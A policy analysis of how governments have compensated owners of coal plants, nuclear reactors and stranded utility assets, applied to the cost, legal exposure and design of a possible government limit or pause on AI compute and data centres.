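In March 2015 the German economy ministry proposed a carbon dioxide levy on power stations more than 20 years old that emitted more than an allowance. Almost all the cost would have fallen on lignite, the most polluting kind of coal. Industry and unions protested, and in July the governing coalition dropped the levy. It decided instead to pay the owners of 2.7 gigawatts of lignite plants to hold them in reserve and then close them. In August the press reported that parliament's research service thought these payments might break European Union rules on state aid. In September the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

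Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, studied how shares in RWE and E.ON, two utilities with lignite plants, responded to announcements. They used the previous 90 days to estimate how each share normally moved with the German market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern in the five days around each announcement. The table gives the average departure for each stage.

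| Stage | RWE | E.ON | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry proposes the levy | +1.2% | +1.1% | No |
| Payments replace the levy | −0.7% | −1.9% | No |
| EU rules put the payments in doubt | −10.2% | −7.2% | Yes |

Sen and von Schickfus calculate that the levy could have cost RWE up to 18 per cent of its profits, yet its shares barely moved. Trading in electricity futures jumped on the day the news came out, which shows that the proposal had surprised the market. They conclude that shareholders cared about the levy but assumed the government would compensate the companies, so they sold only when compensation was in doubt.

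The fall in the last stage is hard to interpret. Most of it came around the Commission's announcement in September, when RWE lost 15 per cent and E.ON 22 per cent. Lignite plants over 20 years old made up 31 per cent of RWE's capacity and only 8 per cent of E.ON's, so E.ON should have lost much less. Four days before the announcement, the press had reported a government-commissioned study which found that energy companies had set aside too little money to close their nuclear plants. E.ON had almost twice RWE's share of nuclear power. Sen and von Schickfus checked whether the nuclear news had affected share prices by looking at EnBW, a utility with nuclear plants but no affected lignite, and found no unusual fall. But public bodies own nearly all of EnBW and its shares rarely trade, so it is probably a poor comparison.

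The calm in March is better evidence. Shareholders may have expected compensation, or expected lobbying to defeat the levy, as it did, but in both cases they expected the government to give way.

AI investors seemed less confident in September 2026, when shares in chipmakers and neoclouds fell after Amodei's first essay. Chipmakers would have little hope of compensation for sales they had not yet made. Data centre owners and their lenders are more like the German utilities, and if they expect compensation, they will keep building however firmly a government announces a limit. A government that doesn't intend to pay should therefore say so before construction starts.

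### Capacity as a commitment against rivals

A company may also build early to influence its competitors. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit showed that sunk costs can help a company by making its threats believable. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and a unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 10 to run. If two companies build at the same time, each sells 20 units at 60 and earns a profit of 400.

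Now suppose one company builds 40 units before the other decides. Their construction cost is sunk, so only the running cost of 10 affects how much it sells, and it will use all 40 units even if a rival arrives. The best the rival can do is sell 10 units at a price of 50, for a profit of 100. If entering the market costs 150, the rival stays out. The first company sells its 40 units at 60 and makes 800, twice what it would have earned by waiting. If it could cancel its capacity and get its money back, it would cut production when the rival entered, and the rival would expect this and enter.

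An AI company with a great deal of compute is in a similar position, because rivals know it will keep selling at any price above its running cost. Minimum payments to cloud companies have the same effect. The advantage is limited while demand exceeds supply, because a new competitor can still charge high prices. It also wears off as chips age, so the company has to keep renewing it. A legal cap on new capacity would protect the leading companies from new rivals even if they did not build ahead of demand.

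Building early can influence a government as well as a rival, as in the example of the plant that does 60 of harm. There is no good evidence that any AI developer has built for this reason, and customer demand is enough to explain most of the construction. But a finished data centre makes a limit more costly, whatever its owner's motive was.

### Exemptions for existing capacity

Governments often make a new rule easier to pass by exempting what already exists. American clean-air rules from 1970 set strict federal limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal plants, and in 1977 Congress required new plants to remove 70 to 90 per cent of the gas. Older plants were exempt from these limits. Di Maria and colleagues explain that owners responded by running old boilers for longer, so pollution fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. The Acid Rain Program was partly meant to close this gap.

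If a limit on compute exempted installed chips, companies could keep every chip they bought before the cut-off, so a company that expected the exemption would have a reason to buy more chips than it needs. The Acid Rain Program avoided this problem by basing each plant's allowance on its fuel use in 1985–87. The government didn't propose the cap until 1989, so plants could not earn a larger allowance by burning more coal in response. A compute limit could also use a past date, and could apply to any model trained after that date, which would remove much of the reason to rush.

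An exemption for chips would matter less as the chips aged, but an exemption for data centres could last for decades, because owners could keep replacing the chips inside. Each new generation of chips would give the same building more compute.

### Compute that accumulates during a pause

A limit that everyone obeys at first may become harder to maintain if companies keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to discover the breach and restart. Two years into the pause, the follower would have 16 times as much compute and need only 5.7 months.

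Inspectors then have to find breaches faster, which costs more. If w is the number of months the follower needs to catch up, the number of findings per month required to deter it is

m = ξ / w

ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat, and equals 0.383 in Gan's example. Each country gains enough from the pause to pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement fails once w drops below 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, it cannot start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends in month 10.9.

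Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out stockpiling before the pause, but its effect follows from the formulas. A follower that doubled its compute just before the pause would begin where it would otherwise have been in month six, and the agreement would fail around month 13 instead of 19. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, the follower would still need a year or more to catch up, however long the pause lasted.

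A rush before the deadline could also make the pause more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses for 12 months, then resumes with more compute and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause at the beginning of the period of rapid progress reduces the total risk, but one that starts after month 12.8 increases it, because the developer spends a year with a much more dangerous model. The calculation assumes that an advance is equally risky at any speed. If faster advances are riskier, even an early pause could do harm, unless the developer had to resume slowly.

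## Paying owners to close

Shareholders who stayed calm when Germany proposed a levy on old lignite plants in 2015 were right to expect compensation. Over the following decade, Germany agreed to pay coal companies about 5 billion euros to close plants early. Alberta, Canada, also paid its coal generators, while the Netherlands gave most of its plants ten years' notice and no money. These governments set their prices through auctions, negotiations, owners' accounts or pressure from the courts, and each method would produce a different price for chips.

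### Germany's auctions for hard coal

Germany's 2020 coal law used reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering to accept less. Owners of hard-coal plants named the price per megawatt at which they would stop burning coal, and the government paid each winner what it had asked, up to a legal maximum.

The first round worked well on price. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), the grid regulator sought 4,000 megawatts and accepted bids for 4,788, because the last winning bid took the total over the target. Bids ranged from 6,047 to 150,000 euros per megawatt and averaged 66,259, well below the maximum of 165,000. The round cost about 317 million euros.

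The regulator ranked bids by dividing the price by the plant's past yearly emissions per megawatt. A plant that asked for 100,000 euros and emitted 5,000 tonnes scored 20 and beat one that asked for 60,000 euros and emitted 2,000 tonnes, which scored 30. New plants use less fuel per unit of power, so they tend to run for more hours and can emit more in a year. Some of the newest plants therefore closed first. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* calls this "clearly inefficient", since older plants that burned more coal for the same power stayed open.

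Moorburg, a 1.6-gigawatt plant in Hamburg, opened only in 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that its owner, the Swedish utility Vattenfall, had written it down by 9.1 billion kronor, about $1 billion, after earlier write-downs of 4 billion kronor. Vattenfall's chief executive, Magnus Hall, called the bid a difficult decision but told a German newspaper, in remarks that RenewEconomy republished, "if you are losing money with it, you have to do something". Moorburg won a place in the auction and stopped selling power at the end of 2020. Vattenfall did not disclose the payment, but at the highest winning price it was at most about 240 million euros. Most of the loss came before the auction, and the government did not compensate Vattenfall for it.

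The scheme may also have kept some loss-making plants open. Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022), in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, suggest that their owners may have waited for an auction instead of closing without compensation.

Competition soon faded. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) shows that owners offered 2,133 megawatts when the regulator wanted 2,481, so every bidder won. The average price rose to about 103,000 euros, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German coal exit on track despite weak third phaseout tender*.

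To counter weak bidding, the law lowered the maximum price over time and let the regulator order the oldest plants to stop burning coal if too few owners came forward. After one undersubscribed round, the regulator ordered the carmaker VW to close a unit at one of its power stations. From the final round in 2023, owners who received an order were paid nothing, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). Bidders in that round asked for only 45,000 to 85,200 euros per megawatt, although there were again too few of them.

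The first five rounds of Germany's coal phase-out auctions cost about 700 million euros for 10 gigawatts, or 70,000 euros per megawatt, according to a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen. They think auctions could be the cheapest way to phase out coal. The Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) summarises the study.

### The negotiated price of lignite

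Lignite contains too little energy to be worth transporting far, so lignite plants are built beside their mines, and closing one affects the other. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned 90 per cent of Germany's lignite capacity. The government decided that an auction between them would not be competitive and negotiated with them instead, agreeing to pay RWE 2.6 billion euros and LEAG 1.75 billion.

European Union rules limit the aid that governments can give companies, so the European Commission had to check that these payments were not too generous. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) explains the Commission's concerns about Germany's first calculation, which counted profits far into the future. The Commission doubted that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, and it questioned assumptions about carbon prices, which had since risen.

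Russia's invasion of Ukraine then changed the market. In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038, while two older ones stayed open 15 months longer to ease the energy shortage. The payment stayed at 2.6 billion euros, but Germany submitted a new calculation that covered only units closing by March 2025 and their lost profits up to 2026. Because power prices had soared, the lost profits of eight units came to 2.2 billion euros. The compensation was worth 1.7 billion on the same basis, since RWE would receive it in ten yearly instalments. The Commission approved the compensation in December 2023.

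The reasons for paying 2.6 billion had changed completely but the sum had not, which suggests that the two sides bargained over a figure and justified it afterwards. Scott and colleagues report criticism that the government published no formula for the lignite payments.

A payment based on book value would have been much smaller. RWE would have written off 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed, and the other two would have had a combined book value of about 570 million euros in 2030. The actual payment was about 295,000 euros per megawatt, more than four times the average in the auctions. Lignite plants were more profitable than many hard-coal plants, and the payment also had to reflect the mines, so RWE wasn't necessarily overpaid by the full difference.

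Germany avoided guessing future prices in its compensation for LEAG. It will first cover the extra costs of early closure, such as support for workers and restoring the mines. A formula will then determine the lost profits when each plant closes, between 2028 and 2038. The total cannot exceed 1.75 billion euros, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

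### Alberta's yearly payments

In November 2015 Alberta's new government announced that it would end coal power by 2030. Federal rules already limited each unit to about 50 years of operation, which would have closed 12 of the province's 18 units by 2030. The province needed to deal with the other six, some of which could have run into the 2040s, 2050s or beyond.

Its negotiator, Terry Boston, based the price on the owners' accounts. Vriens (2018), who had directed the province's coal transition office, explains in *The End of Coal* that Boston multiplied each unit's 2015 book value by the share of its remaining life that the policy took away. For example, if a unit had a book value of 600 million Canadian dollars and would lose 15 of its remaining 30 years, the owner would get about 300 million, less a deduction for equipment it could reuse to burn gas. Boston preferred this method because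 auditors could check it, while any forecast of future income would be open to dispute.

Alberta agreed to pay three power producers C$1.36 billion to close coal units, in 14 yearly instalments funded by its carbon price on large emitters. In return, the companies waived all legal claims and promised to keep their headquarters in the province and continue investing there. *Alberta makes $1.36-billion deal with power producers to shutter coal units* (Lewis, 2016) reports that shares in TransAlta rose 17 per cent the next day and those in Capital Power almost 10 per cent. The government had also settled a separate dispute over power contracts, which may explain part of the rise.

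The Narwhal's *Nitty Gritty Alberta's Coal Phase Out* cites an earlier report which concluded that 16 of Alberta's 18 coal units could close without compensation, because their owners would already have earned a fair return. TransAlta had proposed a transition that needed no government payment, according to Westmoreland Coal Company's *Notice of Arbitration and Statement of Claim* (2018), and then received C$558 million. The last plant stopped burning coal in June 2024, more than six years early, helped by cheap gas and a rising carbon price. The contracts still had value as a commitment, because neither side could change them alone. The phase-out went ahead even after an opposition party that wanted to reverse much of the climate plan won the 2019 election.

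Westmoreland, an American company that owned mines supplying these plants, got nothing. It took Canada to an international tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement, a process called investor arbitration, and argued that Canada had broken the treaty by compensating only Canadian companies. Westmoreland had meanwhile gone bankrupt and its mines had changed hands, and the tribunal dismissed the claim in 2022, according to Climate Case Chart's *Westmoreland v. Canada*. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* records that another tribunal dismissed a second attempt in December 2024, partly because it came too late. Neither case settled whether a government that pays plant owners must also pay their suppliers.

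### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany had learned from its experience with nuclear power to negotiate over coal. In 2002 the government limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce before closing. In 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension, closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, the last at the end of 2022. Vattenfall said in June 2011 that it expected "fair compensation", as Energia.gr's *Vattenfall Seeks Compensation For German Nuclear Exit* (2011) reported. In 2012 the company took Germany to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, and claimed about 4.7 billion euros.

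On 6 December 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear exit. It ruled that the government had not expropriated the reactors, because it had not acquired them for itself, but that the law still restricted the owners' property and had to treat them fairly. The court found the law unfair to RWE and Vattenfall, which could no longer use all of the electricity allowance they had received in 2002, and to owners that had spent money on their reactors in the few months when the 2010 extension was in force. It did not require payment for the extra years granted in 2010 and then withdrawn.

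In 2020 the same court rejected the government's first attempt to comply with this ruling. In March 2021 the government settled for about 2.4 billion euros, of which 1.425 billion went to Vattenfall, 880 million to RWE, 80 million to EnBW and 42.5 million to E.ON. The companies dropped all their cases, including the arbitration. About 94 per cent of the money was for electricity that the owners could no longer produce, at roughly 33 euros per megawatt-hour.

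The settlement mostly compensated companies for a specific promise that the state had broken. If an AI regulator gave each developer a fixed allowance of training compute and later cancelled it, it could face a similar claim in a German court. Developers would have a weaker case if the government had promised them nothing.

### The Dutch ban

A Dutch law of December 2019 banned coal in power stations from 2030, and from 2025 for two older plants. One of these, Vattenfall's Hemweg plant near Amsterdam, had to stop almost immediately and received 52.5 million euros. The three newest plants had opened only in 2015 and 2016. Their owners, RWE, Uniper and Onyx, got ten years' notice and permission to burn other fuels, such as wood.

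All three sued, and in November 2022 a court in The Hague rejected their claims. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found that the owners could have foreseen stricter climate rules when they decided to build, and that the transition period and the freedom to change fuel made the burden acceptable. RWE and Uniper had also begun arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming about 1.4 billion and 1 billion euros. Both later withdrew, Uniper as a condition of its rescue by the German government, so no arbitral tribunal ruled on whether notice was enough.

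The Dutch government also offered Onyx up to 212.5 million euros to close its plant early, but power prices rose and Onyx kept it running. A payment that a government fixes in advance can quickly become too low.

Closing in 2030 would cut perhaps 25 years from the life of a plant built to last 40, and the court still found the notice sufficient. Because chips lose value so quickly, a closure with three years' notice would cost the owner of a new one a much smaller share of its value.

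### Could American owners demand payment?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Any limit on American data centres would face claims under this clause. Courts distinguish between taking property and restricting its use, and most limits on AI would only restrict its use.

The brewer in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) had built his brewery before the state banned alcohol. The buildings were worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may forbid uses of property that it considers harmful to the public. A wartime case came closer to a pause. In 1942 the federal government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to more urgent work. In *United States v.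 Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the court again refused compensation, noting that the government had not taken over the mines.

The modern test for whether a regulation requires compensation comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The court weighed the size of the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The company lost, partly because it could go on using the station as before.

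Owners of AI chips would probably lose too if they could still serve customers. In the earlier example, a training ban that halved chip rents cut a chip's future earnings by about half, whereas Mugler lost three-quarters of his brewery's value. Companies whose leaders have publicly called for a slower pace would also struggle to claim they were surprised. Their best argument on expectations would be that Washington had encouraged them to build, with tax breaks and a White House Accord that didn't limit the pace of development.

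An order to switch chips off would give owners a stronger case for payment, though perhaps not a winning one. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the court said that a rule which destroys all the value of land usually requires payment, but that an owner of movable business property should know that a new rule "might even render his property economically worthless". Chips are movable property, so the second point applies to them, but the first may apply to data centres because they stand on land.

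In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The landowners could still build once the ban ended. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value a year would lose about 61 per cent over the same period, so its owner could argue that a temporary ban was permanent in practice.

Developers and lenders could claim little for lost contracts. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply when the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The court refused to compensate the buyer because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

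The government would almost certainly have to pay if it seized chips for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment for raisins that growers had to hand over under a price-support scheme. The government might also have to pay if it required companies to admit inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, and this exception might cover evaluators placed inside AI companies if Congress wrote the law carefully.

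No court has ruled on a limit on compute, and the Supreme Court has become more sympathetic to property owners. But under existing case law, paying American owners would mainly be a political choice. Investment treaties could matter more for data centres abroad, where an American cloud company might bring a claim as Vattenfall did.

### How common and how costly compensation has been

Governments have often paid when the law did not clearly require it. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found compensation in 23 of the 43 countries that had pledged to end coal power by a certain date, and also in South Africa, which had no such date. Every country with at least 20 gigawatts of coal plants and an ambitious pledge was paying. The 20 countries that paid nothing had small coal fleets and little or no coal mining.

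The planned payments came to about $209 billion (range $163 billion to $258 billion). Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea accounted for more than 95 per cent of the total. Rich countries or the European Union were to provide about half of it. Compensation from a country's own budget never exceeded 0.1 per cent of its GDP a year.

Companies got a minority of the money. Outside the partnerships in which rich countries fund poorer ones, 23 per cent went to mining and power companies, 65 per cent to developing coal regions and about 6 per cent to unemployment support and retraining.

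On average, governments planned to pay $37.50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that early closure would avoid. Nacke and colleagues applied this price to China and India, which have the largest coal fleets and had not promised to end coal power. Closing plants fast enough to limit warming to 1.5 °C would cost about $2.2 trillion in China and $1 trillion in India. For 2 °C, the figures are $1.6 trillion and $0.8 trillion. The uncertainty is very large, up to $5.3 trillion for China alone.

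The study concludes that compensation is essential for large and rapid closures. Its evidence is strong on how common payment is but weaker on whether payment was necessary. Countries that could afford to pay may have found it easier to make a pledge, and the countries with pledges and payments had only about 16 per cent of the world's coal capacity. Germany considered closing plants without payment but rejected this as too great an interference with property rights, which suggests that the government was worried about legal challenges as well as opposition from owners.

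If the pattern carries over to AI, a small or slow limit would need little compensation and a sudden closure of many data centres would need a lot. China would again be the hardest case, because it could resist joining an agreement unless someone paid, and no other government is likely to compensate China for its chips.

### Who would receive the money

A coal plant usually has one owner, who bears most of the loss if it closes. Several companies share the loss on a chip, so paying the wrong one would not cover that loss.

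In Anthropic's chip lease, for example, a special purpose vehicle owns the racks. If the government paid the vehicle to switch them off while Anthropic kept paying rent, the lenders would have two sources of repayment and Anthropic would bear the whole loss. The government could avoid this by paying the owner only if it released the tenant from paying rent, much as Alberta required companies to give up their claims.

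Whether the lenders got their money back would then depend on the valuation. On the repayment schedule sketched earlier, the vehicle would owe $21.9 billion two years after borrowing $34.5 billion to buy the racks. If the government paid the racks' book value, depreciated over six years, the lenders would receive $23.0 billion, enough to repay them in full. If it paid a market value based on a 30 per cent yearly decline, $16.9 billion, the payment would fall $5 billion short of the debt, and the junior lenders and Broadcom would bear the loss.

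A landlord's building would still have value, so landlords would mainly need help if a closure ended the tenant's lease. A developer's largest loss would be expected profits. Germany paid RWE for lost profits, but compensating AI developers the same way could be ruinously expensive, since slower growth could cut Anthropic's value alone by hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could realistically pay for equipment and perhaps some unavoidable rent, but could hardly pay for growth that had not happened.

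### Pricing chips that lose value

Alberta's method would be the easiest to copy, but chips lose book value faster than coal plants, and their book value also depends on the useful life the owner chooses. Chips that cost $30 billion three years ago have a book value of $12 billion if the owner uses five years, as Amazon does for some servers, and $15 billion if it uses six. A government that announced a payment based on book value would therefore reward companies for adopting longer lives. To prevent this, it would have to use accounts from an earlier date or set one useful life for all companies.

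Book value would also be a poor basis for an offer when rents on older chips rise, as they did in 2026. An owner might refuse, as Onyx refused its offer when power prices rose. If rents collapsed, an offer at book value would be far too generous.

LEAG's arrangement handles this better. The government could fix the formula in advance, calculate the payment from actual rents shortly before closure, and cap it. The cap should fall over time. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value a year loses about 3 per cent a month, so an offer that stayed the same for a year would give owners a reason to wait until its last day. A coming training ban would already be pushing rents down before closure, so owners would argue about what rents would have been without it.

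### An auction with few sellers

Five companies will do most of the world's data centre investment in 2026. That is more than the two lignite owners but far fewer than took part in the hard-coal auctions. Suppose five owners hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the relevant compute. If the government wants to close 60 per cent, it can do so even if any one of them refuses. If it wants to close 80 per cent, it needs the largest owner, because the others hold only 70 per cent. That owner can ask for the maximum price and be sure of winning.

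The German remedy of ordering closures without payment when bids fall short would work here too, and would probably matter more than the bidding. An auction would be most competitive for chips owned by neoclouds and smaller companies, but developers mostly train frontier models on other chips.

The government would need to choose its rule for ranking bids carefully. If it accepted the lowest price per chip, it would mostly buy old chips that their owners were about to retire. Dividing each bid by the chip's computing power would make newer chips more competitive. Critics objected that the German rule closed the newest coal plants first, but a government trying to slow frontier AI would want to retire the newest chips first.

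A buyout would also need a limit on new purchases to work. Closing a coal plant in Germany removed capacity that nobody was likely to rebuild, but an owner paid to scrap chips could spend the money on better ones.

### What a buyout might cost

A rough estimate of the payment to owners is the book value of today's AI chips multiplied by the share of that value left after a notice period. This assumes that the government pays nothing for chips bought after the announcement.

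If three-quarters of the $795 billion that Bank of America expected the five largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 is for AI, and server racks make up two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, they are buying about $400 billion of AI hardware this year. If purchases have doubled every year and the companies spread the cost over six years, the book value in billions of dollars is

400 × (1 + 5/6 × 1/2 + 4/6 × 1/4 + 3/6 × 1/8 + 2/6 × 1/16 + 1/6 × 1/32) ≈ 669

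The table shows how this falls as the notice period gets longer, and what the chips would be worth if they instead lost 30 per cent of their value a year.

| Notice before closure | Book value left | Share left | Value at a 30 per cent yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $669 billion | 100% | $615 billion |
| 18 months | $473 billion | 71% | $360 billion |
| 3 years | $283 billion | 42% | $211 billion |
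| 5 years | $67 billion | 10% | $103 billion |

These figures understate the loss for the whole industry because they leave out neoclouds, SpaceX and Chinese companies. Starting from Gartner's estimate of nearly $1 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 would raise the first figure to about $1.1 trillion. The figures also assume that the chips become worthless, which overstates the loss from most limits. If a training ban halved what chips earn but still let them serve customers, the loss would be about half as large.

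The estimate also excludes buildings and power equipment. On the same assumptions, the five companies have about $376 billion of these, which would still be worth about $307 billion after three years if they lost 6.5 per cent of their value each year. Advance notice would therefore reduce the cost of buying out chips much more than the cost of buying out data centres. A government would save most by leaving the buildings open for other work.

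With 18 months' notice, paying $360 billion for the chips in ten instalments, as Germany is paying RWE, would cost $36 billion a year. That is about 0.11 per cent of American GDP, slightly above the most that any country in Nacke and colleagues' study was paying from its own budget to phase out coal. It is less than half of what the five companies expected to invest in 2026. The sum is large but not impossible if the government acts before the stock of chips doubles again.

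### Would voters accept it?

Voters might object to the recipients more than to the amount. The outcry over OpenAI's talk of a government backstop suggests how they might react. A payment to close differs from a bailout because the company gives something up, but a headline about hundreds of billions of dollars for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would not make this clear.

Coal compensation was easier to defend because most of it went to regions with miners and power-station workers. Data centres employ few people once they are built, so nearly all the money would go to companies and their lenders. Some could go to the few places, such as Loudoun County, that depend on taxes from data centres.

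Paying lenders would be particularly awkward. Investors who bought CoreWeave's bonds at a yield of 15 per cent accepted a high risk for that return, and paying them in full would remove the risk while letting them keep the return. A government could exclude them by paying only what the chips would sell for, but pension funds and insurers hold some AI debt, and their savers would complain.

A government might make payments more acceptable by attaching conditions like Alberta's. It could require companies to drop all legal claims, release their tenants, open their records to inspectors and spend the money on something the public wanted. It could also raise the money from the AI companies that kept running, as Alberta did from large emitters.

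Besides encouraging companies to build more beforehand, an offer to pay might reward those that would have accepted a limit anyway. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked for compensation when it endorsed preparing for a slowdown, and TransAlta likewise first offered to give up coal without government money.

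## Recovering losses through customer charges and bonds

A government can repay owners with money from customers instead of taxpayers. When competition stranded American power plants in the 1990s, states let utilities recover much of the loss through a charge on customers' electricity bills. To close coal plants early, some states now sell bonds backed by such a charge.

### Why American utilities got their money back

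An American utility traditionally had a monopoly in its area. In return it had to serve everyone there, and a state commission approved its large projects and set its prices. The commission calculated the utility's rate base, the investment it had not yet recovered, and let it charge enough to recover this sum and earn a moderate return.

In *Electric Utilities*, a review for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Cohen (1998) explains that this system left utilities with costs that a competitive market would not cover. About a third of these costs came from power plants, especially nuclear ones. Another third came from long-term contracts to buy power, many of which a 1978 federal law had pushed utilities to sign. Some states had set the contract prices by assuming that oil would reach $100 a barrel, but in 1998 it cost less than $15. Most of the rest were past expenses that commissions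 had promised to let utilities collect later. Once customers could buy cheap power from new gas plants, utilities could no longer charge enough to recover all these costs.

Estimates of the total loss ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, though most fell between $100 billion and $200 billion. The consultancy Resource Data International counted $202 billion of above-market costs, $86 billion of them from nuclear plants, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly. Cohen cites a net figure of $122 billion from the same firm. Net figures are lower because they subtract the extra money that old plants, which customers had already paid for, would earn under competition. Fair compensation for a ban on new data centres would also have to subtract gains, because the ban would make a company's installed chips more valuable.

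The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power sales, opened the utilities' transmission lines to competitors in 1996. It expected this to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year. The rule, FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), is better known as Order 888. It also let utilities seek "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" stranded costs from wholesale customers, such as town-owned utilities, that left for a cheaper supplier:

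charge = (old yearly payment − market value of the same power) × years of expected service

If a town had paid its utility $6 million a year for power now worth $4 million, and the utility had expected to serve it for five more years, the town would owe $10 million. The utility had to prove that its expectation was reasonable. Contracts qualified only if they were signed by 11 July 1994, the date of FERC's first proposal on stranded costs, so utilities couldn't enlarge their claims by signing new ones.

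### The argument over the regulatory compact

Supporters of repayment appealed to a "regulatory compact", under which shareholders had accepted lower returns in exchange for confidence that they would recover sensible investments. FERC agreed that it "cannot change the rules of the game" without a way to recover the resulting costs, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2000), upheld its policy. Utilities also argued that customers should bear the loss because state regulators had approved the nuclear plants, according to The American Prospect's *Power Play* (2001). They threatened to challenge in court any plan that did not repay them in full. Some economists added that investors who lost money this way would charge more to finance future plants.

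Opponents replied that the compact gave utilities a reasonable opportunity to recover their costs but did not guarantee recovery. *FERC Should Not Assist Stranded Cost Recovery*, a submission from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the compact "pretended" and pointed out that nobody had consulted the customers. Others said that utilities had seen deregulation coming, and that repayment would reward bad decisions and keep prices high.

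Cohen found the economic arguments on both sides weak and concluded that repayment was "more a question of fairness and politics than of economic efficiency". According to Cohen, utilities had a stronger claim to repayment for contracts that governments had made them sign than for nuclear plants they had largely chosen to build.

Most states that had settled on a method by 1998 used a surcharge on each kilowatt-hour. Rhode Island set its surcharge at 2.8 cents. California's version, the competition transition charge, had no fixed rate. The state capped the price that households and small businesses paid, and the utility kept whatever remained after paying for power, delivery and other costs. With a cap of 10 cents and 5 cents of delivery and other costs, a utility that paid 3 cents for power kept 2 cents towards its stranded costs. If power cost 5 cents, the utility recovered nothing, and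 if power cost more than that, the utility lost money on every sale.

Wholesale electricity prices soared in California in 2000, and the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) examines how parts of the state's restructuring plan turned market stress into a crisis. A repayment scheme that depends on a volatile price can therefore fail to protect owners as intended, and chip rents are at least as volatile as power prices were.

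### How securitisation works

Securitisation means selling bonds repaid from a dedicated stream of income. To use it for a power plant, a state first passes a law that allows a special charge on electricity bills. The utility then asks its commission to approve the cost of closing the plant. If the commission agrees, the utility sets up a separate company and gives it the legal right to collect the charge. That company sells bonds and passes the cash to the utility, and customers repay the bonds over many years.

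Two features make the bonds very safe. Customers can't avoid the charge by changing supplier, a condition that a bill in the Michigan Legislature (2025) calls "nonbypassable". The commission also adjusts the charge regularly, so the charge per unit rises if people use less electricity. The bonds therefore usually have the highest credit rating and pay low interest. This saves customers money because they would otherwise keep paying for the closed plant at the utility's normal rate of return, part of which goes to shareholders.

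Missouri used this method for Rush Island, a coal plant near St. Louis that closed in October 2024, well before its owner, Ameren Missouri, had recovered the plant's cost. Ameren asked to securitise $512.8 million, and the Missouri Public Service Commission allowed an estimated $461.4 million after finding that customers would benefit. Ameren Missouri's *$476,121,000 Securitized Utility Tariff Bonds, Series 2024-A* (2024), the prospectus for the bonds, gives an interest rate of 4.85 per cent and a final scheduled payment in October 2039.

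Customers would pay about $45.4 million a year in equal payments over 15 years. At an assumed utility return of 7.5 per cent, they would pay $53.9 million a year. The difference of $8.5 million a year is worth about $75 million today at the higher rate. Ameren similarly expected customers to save almost $76 million, with the average customer paying about $1.71 a month, although it was then planning a larger bond issue (Kite 2023).

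A utility can reinvest the money it raises from bonds. Ameren Missouri (2025) listed the projects to which it had allocated its bond money, including a 200-megawatt solar farm. Reinvestment suited a state that was replacing coal, but an AI company that reinvested in new compute could undo the closure.

Large customers may try to avoid the charge. When Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, securitised the cost of closing coal units, the industrial company Hemlock argued that its special long-term rate exempted it from the charge, according to Citizens Utility Board of Michigan's *Securitization cases*. Each exemption would leave other customers with a larger share of the bill.

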